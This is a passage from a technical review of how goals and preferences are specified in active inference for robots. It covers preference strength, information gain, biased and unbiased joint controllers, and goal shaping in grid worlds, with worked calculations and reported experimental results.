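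If the preference covers only observations, the planner still works, but its risk can't fall below 0.105. The contradiction becomes serious when a designer wants one system to have preferences over both states and observations. In that case, Champion and colleagues recommend writing the preference over states and using the sensor model to calculate the matching preference over observations. In the camera example, the preference for "held" has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

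Some tasks have no preferred reading at all. An inspection robot should find out whether a pipe leaks, and neither "leak" nor "no leak" is a reading that it should bring about. Information gain rewards learning in general, but doesn't single out the pipe. Walraven and colleagues address this by imagining that the robot guesses whether there is a leak and prefers the observation "correct guess". If $p_l$ is the robot's belief in answer $l$, and $c$ and $w$ are the preferences for a correct and a wrong guess, this adds the following term to the expected free energy:

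$$\min_l \big[-p_l \ln c - (1-p_l)\ln w\big]$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$, a robot that is 60 per cent sure of its best guess receives a penalty of 0.98, and one that is 99 per cent sure receives a penalty of 0.13. If both preferences are 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the robot believes, so it has no reason to inspect anything. The ratio of $c$ to $w$ therefore sets how much this knowledge is worth.

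Walraven and colleagues tested the method in a simulated plant, where an agent had to check a pipe for leaks and reach its destination before a deadline. It first had to switch off a pump, because a leak in a second pipe could otherwise produce the same reading. They compared the method over 100 runs with a planner that earned a large reward for arriving with little uncertainty about the leak. Both planners always arrived on time. When a blocked path left time only for a quick, noisy inspection, the active inference agent finished with an average uncertainty (entropy) of 0.15, against 0.49 for the other planner. Some of that gap may come from how they designed the other planner's reward, which didn't credit each reduction in uncertainty separately.

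### When the robot maximises reward

A designer who converts a reward function into a preference may expect the robot to earn as much reward as possible. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it does so under the following conditions:

- The numbers of states, actions and time steps are finite, and the number of time steps is fixed.
- The agent knows the reward function and the probability of every change of state.
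- The agent infers hidden states exactly, as Bayes' rule would.
- The preference strength $\lambda$ grows without limit, so that the preference concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward.

Under these conditions, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. The last condition describes a limit, so in practice the designer has to choose a large but finite $\lambda$. A preference that gave zero probability to everything but the best outcome would bring back the infinite scores from the collision example.

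When several plans earn the same reward, the agent favours the one that leaves its future states most uncertain, provided that its observations will reveal which state it has reached. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open. If a room has two equally good docks, the agent prefers a plan that is equally likely to end at either dock over one that always ends at the same dock. This may not suit a designer who wants people in the room to be able to predict where the robot will go.

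The best fixed sequence of actions is also not always the best way to behave. Suppose the robot can drive to a fork where one of two branches leads to the dock. Each branch is equally likely to be the right one, and the robot's camera will show which it is when the robot arrives. The robot can instead take a longer route that reaches the dock 70 per cent of the time. Docking earns one point and anything else earns none.

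The standard scheme in active inference compares action sequences that are fixed in advance. "Fork, then left" and "fork, then right" each have an expected reward of 0.5, so a planner with a very large $\lambda$ takes the long way round, which has an expected reward of 0.7. But a robot that drove to the fork, looked, and then turned the correct way would dock every time.

For this reason, Da Costa and colleagues can guarantee that the standard scheme maximizes reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead. For longer tasks they use sophisticated inference, a later scheme that works out what the robot would do after each possible observation. As $\lambda$ grows, this scheme coincides with backward induction, a classical method that finds the best action at the last step and works back to the first. It then earns the most reward over any finite number of steps. The guarantee depends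 on exact inference, which the published version of sophisticated inference generally doesn't perform because of the computation required.

### Matching a distribution or maximising its log-probability

With a finite $\lambda$, it matters whether the planner scores outcomes by their log preference or by risk. For example, in a nine-tile grid world, similar to those in which Torresan and colleagues compared hard and soft preferences, a designer might set a preference of 0.92 for the goal tile and 0.01 for each of the other eight. One plan reaches the goal 40 per cent of the time and otherwise ends on one particular wrong tile. The other is equally likely to end on any of the nine tiles.

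| | 40 per cent plan | Wholly unpredictable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Expected log preference | −2.80 | −4.10 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0.67 | 2.20 |
| Risk | 2.12 | 1.91 |

For the 40 per cent plan, the risk is

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.92} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.01} = -0.33 + 2.46 = 2.12$$

apart from rounding. For the unpredictable plan it is

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\ln\frac{1/9}{0.92} + \tfrac{8}{9}\ln\frac{1/9}{0.01} = -0.23 + 2.14 = 1.91$$

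A planner that maximises expected log preference chooses the plan that reaches the goal more often, while a planner that minimises risk chooses the plan that reaches it only one time in nine.

This happens because risk equals the negative expected log preference minus the entropy of the outcome. The preference spreads 8 per cent of its probability evenly over the wrong tiles, so a plan that puts 60 per cent on a single wrong tile matches it poorly. The unpredictable plan spreads its failures as the preference does, and this outweighs its lower chance of success. The designer probably used 0.01 to mean "avoid these tiles" and had no view on how failures should spread among them.

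Whether adding the ambiguity term corrects the choice depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the movement is unpredictable, as on a slippery floor, but the robot can see exactly which tile it has reached, ambiguity is zero for both plans and the unpredictable one still wins. The score counts finding out where the robot has slid to as a gain in information. If the robot instead always stops on the same tile and a faulty sensor reports one of the nine at random, the ambiguity is 2.20, which cancels the credit for entropy, and the 40 per cent plan wins.

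The designer can also strengthen the preference by raising the goal's share, which increases the difference in expected log preference between the plans but does not change their entropies. If the other tiles share the rest equally, the 40 per cent plan has the lower risk once the goal's preference exceeds about 0.961. When the goal tile earns one point and the others none, this requires raising $\lambda$ from 4.5 to 5.3. Two preferences that both treat the goal as almost certain can therefore lead to opposite choices.

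Matching is the right objective when the designer wants a spread of outcomes, such as a patrol robot spending 60 per cent of its time in one corridor and 40 per cent in another. For a docking robot, the designer uses the probabilities on unwanted outcomes only to show how unwanted they are, so maximising the expected log preference is a better fit.

### What information gain makes up for

The fork example raises the question of whether information gain can compensate for a planner that fixes its actions in advance. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes expected free energy as given and asks how much reward an agent loses by following it.

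The comparison relies on a belief MDP, a decision problem that treats the agent's beliefs as its states. The best possible agent in such a problem, called Bayes-optimal, plans knowing that each future observation will change its beliefs. It will drive to the fork without any bonus for learning, because it foresees that the camera will show it where to turn. Wei shows that standard active inference is also a belief MDP, except that the planner predicts how its beliefs will evolve as though it would receive no more observations, and it adds information gain to the reward.

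A naive planner that ignores future observations takes the long way round, but adding a bonus for information gain can correct this. At the fork, the robot can use the camera to settle a question with even odds, which gives an information gain of 0.69. Driving there therefore scores $0.5\lambda + 0.69$, against $0.7\lambda$ for the long way round. The robot drives to the fork whenever $\lambda$ is below about 3.5, and after looking, it plans again and goes to the dock.

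The bonus is only an approximation because it measures how much the robot learns, not how useful the knowledge is. If the robot could learn an equally uncertain but irrelevant fact by driving to a window, the bonus for going there would also be 0.69.

Wei's main result is a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal one. For the naive planner the limit is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(\kappa+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I$$

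and for active inference it is lower by

$$\frac{\kappa+1}{1-\gamma}\, I$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than one, makes later rewards count for less, and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. $I$ is the average information gain along the Bayes-optimal agent's path. $\kappa$ bounds how much more often the other planners reach a given situation than the Bayes-optimal agent does, and $\varepsilon$ is the average loss those planners would assign to the Bayes-optimal agent's choices.

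The proof assumes that all the agents know how the world works and update their beliefs exactly. It also needs three assumptions about the task and the planners:

- A new observation improves the expected reward by at least as much as it reduces the information left to gain, on average along the Bayes-optimal agent's path.
- The quantity $\varepsilon$ is no larger for active inference than for the naive planner.
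- Every action brings an information gain of at least 2.

The last of these assumptions is demanding. A robot that learned which of seven equally likely situations it was in would gain only 1.95 nats of information, and the proof requires more than that at every step. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many real problems the uncertainty disappears after a few steps, and the three kinds of agent then behave almost alike.

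The limits on regret are also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa = 2$, an average information gain of 2, and log preferences between −3 and 0 as the rewards, the part of the limit that depends on information is 1,620 for the naive planner and 1,560 for active inference. But no agent could lose more than 30 in this problem. A smaller upper limit on regret also doesn't prove that regret is smaller. Wei's result explains why a bonus for information can help a planner that doesn't foresee its own learning, but it gives no estimate of how much reward a particular robot would gain.

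### Where the robot stops exploring

After dividing the score by $\lambda$, Wei writes what the agent maximises at each step as

$$R + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, IG$$

where $IG$ is the information gain. As $\lambda$ grows, the agent pursues only reward. If $\lambda$ is too small, it may keep collecting information at the expense of its task. Wei therefore advises setting the preference so that the total reward outweighs the total information.

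For any two plans, the designer can calculate where the choice changes. Suppose a robot arm can grasp for a cup now, with an expected reward of 0.8 and nothing to learn, or first look behind a box. Looking has an expected reward of 0.1 and an information gain of 0.69. The two plans are equal when

$$0.8\lambda = 0.1\lambda + 0.69, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.69}{0.7} \approx 0.99$$

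The robot looks behind the box when $\lambda$ is below this value and grasps when it is above. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, looking scores 0.74 and grasping scores 0.40. With $\lambda$ at 2, grasping scores 1.60 and looking scores 0.89. If one look resolves the robot's uncertainty, a second would provide no new information, so the robot grasps even with a weak preference.

The same calculation shows that the units of the reward matter. If a designer scores tasks out of 100 instead of out of one and keeps $\lambda$ the same, the preference becomes 100 times as strong. The arm that looked behind the box at $\lambda = 0.5$ now grasps immediately. Multiplying all rewards by 100 doesn't change which behaviour is best in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can in active inference, because the information gain isn't multiplied as well.

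The right strength also depends on the planner. Sophisticated inference accounts for future observations when planning, so its score already includes the reward that information will lead to. Wei points out that the score then adds information gain to this value, and the agent no longer approximates a Bayes-optimal agent. A designer who replaces a standard planner with a sophisticated one may need to raise $\lambda$ to keep the robot on its task.

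### A robot arm with two settings

Kentaro Fujii and Shingo Murata of Keio University tested the effect of preference strength on a physical robot. Their December 2025 paper, *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, describes an arm with six degrees of freedom, including the gripper, in front of a dish, a pot and a pan. The scene also contained a blue ball, a red ball or both. A camera opposite the robot supplied its observations. When the pot's lid was on, the robot couldn't see whether there was a ball inside.

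The experimenters first recorded demonstrations by hand-moving a second arm linked to the robot's. They defined eight behaviours, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan, and demonstrated every workable pair five times. There were 36 pairs for scenes with one ball and 72 for scenes with two, for a total of at least 540 demonstrations. Each lasted 20 seconds and consisted of 100 camera images and joint positions.

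From these recordings, the system learned three models. One predicts camera images from hidden states that change at a slow and a fast rate. Another compresses ten seconds of arm movement into one of 64 codes, and the third predicts the slow hidden state that each code would lead to. To act, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the situation ten seconds ahead for each of the 64 codes.
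2. It turns each prediction into an image and compares that with a goal image.
3. It combines the result with the information gain and selects the code with the lowest expected free energy.
4. It converts the code back into arm movements and carries them out.

Evaluating all 64 codes took 2.4 milliseconds, against 71.8 milliseconds when the system simulated each movement step by step.

The preference is a bell curve around the goal image, so the robot compares images with the goal pixel by pixel. Pixel comparison often fails, but this set-up avoids two of the usual problems. The camera stays still, and the comparison doesn't have to detect whether a small push brings a ball closer, because some of the planner's 64 predictions should already show the finished task.

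Fujii and Murata ran 140 trials with the balls and 24 with the lid. A trial succeeded if the object reached the position shown in the goal image within ten seconds. They compared the full system with two reduced versions and with a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to imitate demonstrations. The diffusion policy received the same kind of goal image.

| Success rate (per cent) | Full system | Diffusion policy | Without slow and fast states | Without the model that predicts from codes |
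|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the red ball | 61.4 | 18.6 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| Moving the blue ball | 74.3 | 25.7 | 51.4 | 21.4 |
| Opening the lid | 75.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Closing the lid | 100.0 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| All trials | 70.7 | 24.4 | 51.2 | 37.2 |

The full system failed mainly because its predictions were wrong. In some trials it closed the gripper on nothing and moved it to the goal, after predicting an image with the ball in place. For one code, it predicted red balls on both the dish and the pan when the scene contained only a blue one. A well-chosen preference can't prevent such errors, because the planner applies the preference to predicted images.

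On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, the advantage over the diffusion policy was much smaller: the system succeeded in 37.5 per cent of trials and the diffusion policy in 34.8 per cent. The system opened and closed a drawer in 93.8 per cent of trials but never switched a light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did in 52.6 per cent. A lit bulb may change too few pixels to affect how well the image matches the preference, though Fujii and Murata didn't test that explanation. Since none of these systems learned from a reward function, the results don't show whether a preference works better than a reward.

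To test exploration, the experimenters put the blue ball in the pan and closed the lid, so the pot might or might not contain the red ball. They then calculated the expected free energy of two of the robot's options at two preference strengths. They call the preference strength the precision, although it is half the precision as usually defined. It plays the role of $\lambda$ when the reward is the negative squared pixel error.

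| Preference strength | Moving the blue ball to the dish | Opening the lid | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 42,100 | 145,000 | moved the ball |
| $10^{-4}$ | −4.67 | −6.11 | opened the lid |

If the errors and information gains were the same at both strengths, we can calculate them from these four values. Moving the ball has a squared error of about 421 and an information gain of about 4.7. Opening the lid has a squared error of about 1,450 and an information gain of about 6.3. The choice therefore changes at a strength of about 0.0015. A strength of $10^2$ is more than 60,000 times too high for the robot to choose the lid, and $10^{-4}$ is about 15 times lower than it needs to be.

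That threshold applies only to this scene and image size. Doubling the width and height of the images would roughly quadruple each squared error but leave the information gained from opening the lid much the same, so the threshold would fall to about 0.0004.

Fujii and Murata chose both strengths, so the robot didn't determine for itself that it should look in the pot. They list the dependence on a "manually tuned hyperparameter" among the system's limitations and propose developing a mechanism that switches between pursuing the goal and exploring. They didn't test whether opening the lid helped the robot complete a task afterwards.

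## Building the goal into low-level control

After a planner chooses a movement, a controller has to bring each joint to the right angle, correcting it many times a second. An attractor prior lets the designer write the goal directly into that controller.

Suppose the elbow of a robot arm is at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and should move to 1.0 radian (57 degrees). A classical controller subtracts the sensor reading from the target and converts the difference into torque. The standard active inference controller instead shifts its estimate of the joint's angle towards the target, then applies torque until the sensor reading matches the estimate.

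### The controller for one joint

Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato (2019), in *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference*, developed this scheme for industrial arms. The controller doesn't keep a full probability distribution over the joint's angle. It tracks only the mean, $\mu$, which is called the belief, and a matching belief about velocity, $\mu'$. The attractor prior states how the angle should change:

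$$f(\mu) = \mu_{\text{goal}} - \mu$$

This is the dock robot's attractor prior with $k$ set to 1 per second, so the expected velocity at 0.8 radians from the goal is 0.8 radians per second. The function doesn't include the arm's mass or motors. Pezzato and colleagues call it a reference model because it specifies how the arm should behave, while the controller makes the arm behave that way.

With a position sensor alone, the free energy is

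$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pi_y\,(y-\mu)^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Pi_\mu\,(\mu' + \mu - \mu_{\text{goal}})^2$$

apart from a constant. The first bracket is the sensor prediction error, the gap between the reading $y$ and the belief. The second measures how far the believed motion departs from the attractor prior. $\Pi_y$ and $\Pi_\mu$ are the precisions of the sensor and of the prior. The full controller adds a similar pair of terms for velocity and acceleration. It repeats three steps:

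1. It reads the sensors and computes the prediction errors.
2. It updates the belief to reduce free energy: $\dot\mu = \mu' + \kappa_\mu\big[\Pi_y(y-\mu) - \Pi_\mu(\mu'+\mu-\mu_{\text{goal}})\big]$.
3. It changes the torque $u$ to bring the readings closer to the belief: $\dot u = -\kappa_a\big[\Pi_y(y-\mu) + \Pi_{y'}(y'-\mu')\big]$, where $y'$ is the velocity reading and $\Pi_{y'}$ its precision.

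The goal doesn't appear in the third step, so it affects the motor only through the belief. If the belief has risen to 0.3 while the joint is still at 0.2, the position error is −0.1 and the controller increases the torque. As the joint moves, the reading follows the belief, and the belief moves closer to the goal. When the joint comes to rest with the reading and the belief both at 1.0, every error is zero.

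For one joint, the designer supplies seven numbers: the target, four precisions and the two learning rates, $\kappa_\mu$ and $\kappa_a$. An arm with seven joints needs seven targets, but Pezzato and colleagues use the same precisions for every joint. The third step also depends on how torque affects the sensor readings. According to Lanillos and colleagues, the controller encodes only the sign of that relationship and relies on feedback to correct the resulting errors.

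The designer therefore doesn't need an accurate model of the arm or its load. In tests on a real seven-joint arm, Pezzato and colleagues found that their controller adapted better than model reference adaptive control, an established method that also makes a robot follow a reference model.

### When something blocks the joint

Now suppose a box stops the elbow at 0.2 radians. The sensor works perfectly and keeps reading 0.2, while the goal remains 1.0. In the static case, where the believed velocity is zero, the belief settles at the precision-weighted average of the two:

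$$\mu = \frac{\Pi_y\,y + \Pi_\mu\,\mu_{\text{goal}}}{\Pi_y + \Pi_\mu}$$

With equal precisions this gives (0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.6 radians, which is 23 degrees away from the joint's actual position. If the sensor has nine times the weight of the prior, the belief is (9 × 0.2 + 1.0)/10 = 0.28 radians, which is much closer but still wrong.

The believed velocity can be nonzero because the prior implies that the joint should be moving. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated arm in which an obstacle held a joint at −0.355 radians, the goal was −0.2 and the precisions were equal. The believed velocity was 0.053 radians per second, and the believed position settled at −0.304 radians. The static formula would have given −0.278, so the believed motion reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

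A separate problem is that torque builds up while the elbow is stuck, because the third step keeps adding it as long as the reading differs from the belief. Control engineers call this integrator windup. When somebody removes the box, the accumulated torque swings the arm past its target.

A designer might try to correct the belief by giving the sensor more weight. The table shows the static belief for four settings, and how fast the torque grows if $\kappa_a$ is 1.

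| Sensor precision | Prior precision | Belief (rad) | Torque added per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The belief depends only on the ratio of the precisions, but the torque also depends on their sizes. Raising the sensor precision to 9 improves the estimate and makes the arm push harder against the box. Lowering the prior precision to 1/9 improves the estimate equally but makes the arm sluggish. If the prior precision falls to zero, the controller estimates the angle correctly but never moves the joint.

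### Precisions that do two jobs

Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning*, analysed this coupling by adding a time constant, $\tau$, to the attractor prior:

$$f(\mu) = \frac{\mu_{\text{goal}} - \mu}{\tau}$$

A small $\tau$ requires fast motion and pulls the belief strongly towards the goal. With equal precisions, setting $\tau$ to one third gives the goal nine times the sensor's weight, and the belief about the blocked elbow rises to 0.92. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the belief becomes the goal and the scheme turns into a PI controller, a standard design that responds to the current error and its accumulated sum. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the scheme becomes a pure filter, which estimates the state but exerts no control. Any value in between gives up some estimation accuracy in exchange for control.

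In an ordinary filter, a sensor's precision describes how noisy the sensor is, and an engineer can measure it before switching the robot on. In this controller it is also a gain that determines how hard the motors respond. Baioumy and colleagues let the controller learn its precisions by reducing free energy, and the variances it learned were much larger than the real sensor noise. The update rule explains why, since for a single reading it sets the sensor's variance to

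$$\sigma_y = (y - \mu)^2$$

When the belief about the blocked elbow is 0.6, this variance is 0.16, a typical error of 0.4 radians, even if the encoder is accurate to a thousandth of a radian. The new variance then changes the belief, so learning continues. In the 2020 paper's terms, the precisions have lost their physical meaning. A maintenance engineer who took the learned value as a measure of sensor quality might replace a working encoder.

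The coupling also makes the controller hard to tune. Baioumy and colleagues tested Pezzato's controller on a pick-and-place task with a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm. They started from a well-tuned version, with a position sensor precision of 1.5 and a prior precision of 0.1, and raised the prior precision. They then repeated the test with the controller adjusting $\tau$ and the sensor precisions as it ran.

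| Prior precision | Mean error, fixed settings | Mean error, adjusted settings | Belief if the elbow is blocked (static formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.032 | 0.40 |

At a prior precision of 0.3, the arm with fixed settings oscillated and never settled at its target, although the target was the same in every test. The last column applies the elbow example to the fixed settings and shows that even the well-tuned version would have a biased belief. The reported errors may also understate how far the arm was from its target, because the formula that Baioumy and colleagues print for them measures the distance from the target to the belief, which is biased towards the target.

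Automatic adjustment clearly helped, but the experimenters had to cap $\tau$ because the learning rule could make it so large that the controller stopped controlling the robot. When they also let the controller learn the precisions of the prior, performance fell considerably.

A wrong belief matters most when another part of the robot, such as a fault detector, relies on it. The elbow's encoder is working, but its reading differs from the belief by 0.4 radians. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues point out in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) that a detector that monitors this difference can report a collision as a broken sensor. Even giving the arm a new target makes the difference jump. Raising the alarm threshold prevents these false alarms but causes the detector to miss small faults.

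### Moving the goal out of the belief

The 2021 paper introduced a controller that separates the two jobs, and the 2022 paper developed it further. The standard controller's model contains states and observations. The unbiased controller's model also contains the action:

$$p(x,u,y) = p(u \mid x)\;p(y \mid x)\;p(x)$$

The designer puts the goal in the control term, $p(u \mid x)$, which gives the most probable action in each state. The state prior, $p(x)$, no longer refers to the goal. For one joint, the free energy becomes

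$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(y-\mu_x)^2}{\sigma_y} + \frac{(\mu_x-\hat{x})^2}{\sigma_x} + \frac{(\mu_u - f^*(\mu_x,\mu_{\text{goal}}))^2}{\sigma_u}\right]$$

plus a constant. Here $\mu_x$ is the belief about the angle, $\mu_u$ is the action, and $\hat{x}$ is a prediction of the current angle from the previous belief. In these experiments the prediction simply assumes that the joint keeps its current velocity. The function $f^*$ can be any ordinary control rule, such as torque proportional to the distance from the goal.

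The third term includes both the goal and the belief, so it could still pull the belief until the action matches $f^*$. From then on the term is zero, and the belief settles at a weighted average of the reading and the prediction. If the controller's belief is that the blocked elbow is stationary at 0.2, the prediction and the reading are both 0.2, so the belief stays at 0.2 whatever the precisions are. A proportional rule with a gain of 5 then applies a steady torque of 5 × 0.8 = 4 newton metres.

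In the 2022 study, Baioumy and colleagues tested both controllers on a simulated arm with two joints. Each controller attempted 100 reaching tasks, both with free movement and with a randomly timed collision that blocked the arm for one to three seconds. The figures are averages.

| | Final error (rad) | Settling time (s) | Overshoot (per cent) | Error of the belief (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, free movement | 0.00003 | 3.70 | 0.12 | 0.042 |
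| Unbiased, free movement | 0.0058 | 5.15 | 8.44 | 0.0004 |
| Standard, collision | 0.00006 | 5.04 | 43.90 | 0.170 |
| Unbiased, collision | 0.0053 | 5.86 | 11.65 | 0.0005 |

The unbiased controller's belief was about 95 times as accurate as the standard controller's in free movement and over 300 times as accurate with a collision. After a collision, the standard controller overshot almost four times as far. But in free movement it settled sooner, overshot less and finished closer to its target, and its final error was smaller after collisions too. An error of 0.0058 radians is only a third of a degree, which many tasks would tolerate, but the results don't show that the unbiased controller moves the arm better in general.

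The change to the model improved the belief and helped reduce the overshoot. The overshoot also fell because the unbiased controller used a PID rule, which adds a response to the error's rate of change to the two parts of a PI controller, and could cap the accumulated part without capping the others. Engineers already use such caps to prevent windup in controllers that don't use active inference.

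The experimenters first tested both controllers on a real seven-joint Panda arm, using a target that moved in a smooth wave. The standard controller never caught up with the target, partly because its prior accepts only a target position, whereas the unbiased controller also received a target velocity. Tuning the standard controller to react faster would have made it overshoot dangerously after a collision. In a second test, a person pushed, pulled and held the arm while it was supposed to stay in place. With the standard controller, the arm overshot strongly when released, which could injure someone or crush the fruit and vegetables that the researchers wanted the robot to handle in a shop. The unbiased controller performed well but was slow to remove the last of its error. The paper presents these results as plots of single joints and a video, without averages over repeated trials, so the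 evidence from the real arm is weaker than that from the simulation.

In the 2021 study, an accurate belief let a simulated arm with a camera compensate for a failed sensor. The encoder on the first joint froze during a movement. The robot detected the fault and, 60 milliseconds after the freeze began, set the encoder's precision to zero and relied on the camera. The joint finished 0.003 radians from its target, compared with 0.167 radians when the robot kept trusting the encoder. Here the precision expresses how far the robot should trust a sensor.

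In both designs, the target is the easy part of the specification because it is a single angle that the designer can state and check. The unbiased controller still needs precisions and learning rates, and a PID rule adds three gains. The unbiased controller lets the designer change those gains without changing the robot's estimate of where its arm is, which is an advantage, but the active inference part contributes less to the control. Once the action has converged, it equals $f^*$, so the designer has in effect chosen a classical controller and written it as a probability distribution.

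### The case for the bias

In a survey published before the 2022 comparison, Lanillos and colleagues, including Baioumy and Pezzato, treat the bias as both a potential benefit and an open problem. They argue that a robot can manage with a very simple model if its actions make the world conform to that model. This might reduce the data that robots need, because learning an accurate model of the world would take enormous amounts.

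When the elbow is free, the controller applies torque until the arm moves roughly as the attractor prior prescribes, even though the prior poorly describes how motors and gravity move an arm. When the box is in the way, the controller can't make the arm follow the prior, and its estimate of the arm's position is wrong just when the robot most needs an accurate one. A simple model doesn't require a biased belief, since the unbiased controller also works without an accurate model of the arm and assumes only that each joint keeps its current velocity.

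Some robots could tolerate the bias. If a collision detector and a planner use the raw encoder readings, an error in the controller's internal estimate does little harm, though the windup remains. Lanillos and colleagues themselves ask what the belief is for if it doesn't represent the actual state, and they suggest including the action in the generative model, as the unbiased controller does.

### Other places to put the goal

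A designer can also attach the target to the next state instead of the current one. *Variational Inference for Predictive and Reactive Controllers*, by Baioumy, Mattamala and Hawes, gives a controller a model of how actions change the state and a prior that places the next state on the desired path. The controller then searches for an action that would take it there. The target could still bias the estimate of the current state, because the dynamics model links the two states. But the controller adjusts its action in much larger steps than its beliefs, so it should reduce the mismatch mostly by changing the action.

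The new controller and the standard one each had to make a simulated weight on a spring follow a target moving back and forth between −1 and 1 metre. When one cycle took 21 seconds, the mean error was 0.175 metres with the standard controller and 0.053 with the new one. When it took 6.3 seconds, the errors were 0.452 and 0.012. The new controller had a model of the weight and spring that the standard one lacked, so these figures don't isolate the effect of changing where the goal is specified.

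Recent controllers differ in where they put the goal. The whole-body controller in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025) still guides the robot through the dynamics of its beliefs. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026) keep the goal out of the state estimate in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*. Their simulated arm has three to six links and must touch two of four objects at once, using any part of its length.

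The controller predicts its next state with a model of the arm's dynamics, then corrects the prediction with the measured joint angles. Neither step refers to the goal. To act, it samples 32 or 64 random torque sequences, predicts where each would take the arm, and scores those positions with

$$\ln C = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k p_k\,(1-\phi_k)^2 + \text{const.}$$

where $\phi_k$ measures how well the arm covers object $k$, from 0 to 1, and $p_k$ is the probability that the user wants it covered. It applies the first torque of the best sequence for a short time and then plans again. This brings the preference back to its role as a yardstick for plans, even at the level of torques.

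With this form, the designer doesn't have to choose joint angles, since any pose that covers the right objects will do. But the controller needs a dynamics model and has to predict dozens of movements before each action. Paterson and colleagues report that the arm could complete the task, though it succeeded less often when it had to infer the targets from a simulated user's feedback than when it received them directly.

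The joint readings had no added noise, so the experiment wasn't a hard test of state estimation. Removing the goal from the state prior also doesn't guarantee a correct belief. If a box missing from the dynamics model stopped the arm, the model would still predict that the torque had moved the arm closer to the objects. The joint readings would correct that prediction only as far as their precision allowed.

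## Dividing a long task into intermediate goals

A controller can bring a gripper to a cup, but fetching the cup from another room takes many movements in the right order. A planner that compares complete sequences of actions soon runs out of time as tasks get longer. With four possible moves at each step, there are 256 sequences of four moves and more than a trillion of 20. A designer can shorten the search by giving the robot intermediate goals, each of which takes only a few actions to reach.

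### One goal for each time step

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, examine a method they call goal shaping, in which the designer sets a different preference for each time step so that the intermediate goals lead to the final one. They tested it on a three-by-three grid with no obstacles, where each agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents could see which tile they were on but had to learn where each move would take them. They also had no record of their own moves and had to infer them from the tiles they had visited.

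An episode allowed four moves, so there were 256 possible plans. Six of them solve the task, each with two moves down and two to the right in some order. The experimenters gave the agents one of four kinds of preference over their position:

| | Same preference at every step | Goal shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | nearly all probability on the final tile | nearly all probability on the next tile of a chosen path |
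| Soft | probability falls with distance from the final tile | probability falls with distance from the next tile of the path |

They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. All ten agents with hard goals and goal shaping reached the final tile in every episode from episode 8 onwards. Those with soft goals and goal shaping took until about episode 17 to finish their main learning phase, and some still failed in later episodes.

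The agents without goal shaping learned more slowly and less steadily. Their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and in most of the remaining episodes at least 60 per cent of them reached the final tile. Over the whole experiment, agents with soft goals were on the final tile 15 per cent of the time and agents with hard goals 14.2 per cent. The maximum possible is 20 per cent, because the final tile is four moves from the start and an agent can be there for only one of an episode's five time steps. If the figures are shares of all time steps, they correspond to success in 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, that difference is too small to show that soft goals are better.

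The agents without goal shaping learned more about the grid. They eventually found all six routes and learned to estimate accurately where each move leads for more of the tiles, while the agents with goal shaping settled on one route. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this knowledge might help if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this.

Goal shaping unsurprisingly led to faster success, since the designer had already solved the maze and the agents only had to learn which moves would follow the given path. Torresan and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may be unable to specify a path in a more complex environment.

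### Why unfamiliar plans can score well

The agents without goal shaping sometimes gave a better score to plans that failed than to plans they had learned would succeed. The earlier nine-tile calculation helps explain why. With a preference of 0.92 for the goal tile and 0.01 for each of the others, a plan equally likely to end on any tile had a risk of only 1.91. An agent that has rarely tried a plan makes this kind of prediction because it hasn't learned where the plan leads.

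The planner adds up the risk at each of the four moves. If the preference always favours the final tile, even a successful plan scores badly on the first three moves, when the agent is certain to be somewhere else. The table shows the total risk for three plans under a hard preference with the same probabilities.

| What the agent predicts | Final tile preferred at every step | Next tile of the path preferred at each step |
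|---|---|---|
| It will follow the path to the goal | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| It could be on any tile at every step | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| It will miss the preferred tile at every step | 18.4 | 18.4 |

Without goal shaping, the unfamiliar plan has a lower risk than the successful one. Goal shaping makes the successful plan's risk clearly lower, because that plan then matches the preference at every step.

Torresan and colleagues recommend soft goals to limit this effect when there is no goal shaping, but softening the preference doesn't necessarily remove it. If the preferred probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each tile of distance from the goal, the successful plan still has a higher total risk (9.3) than the unfamiliar plan (2.5).

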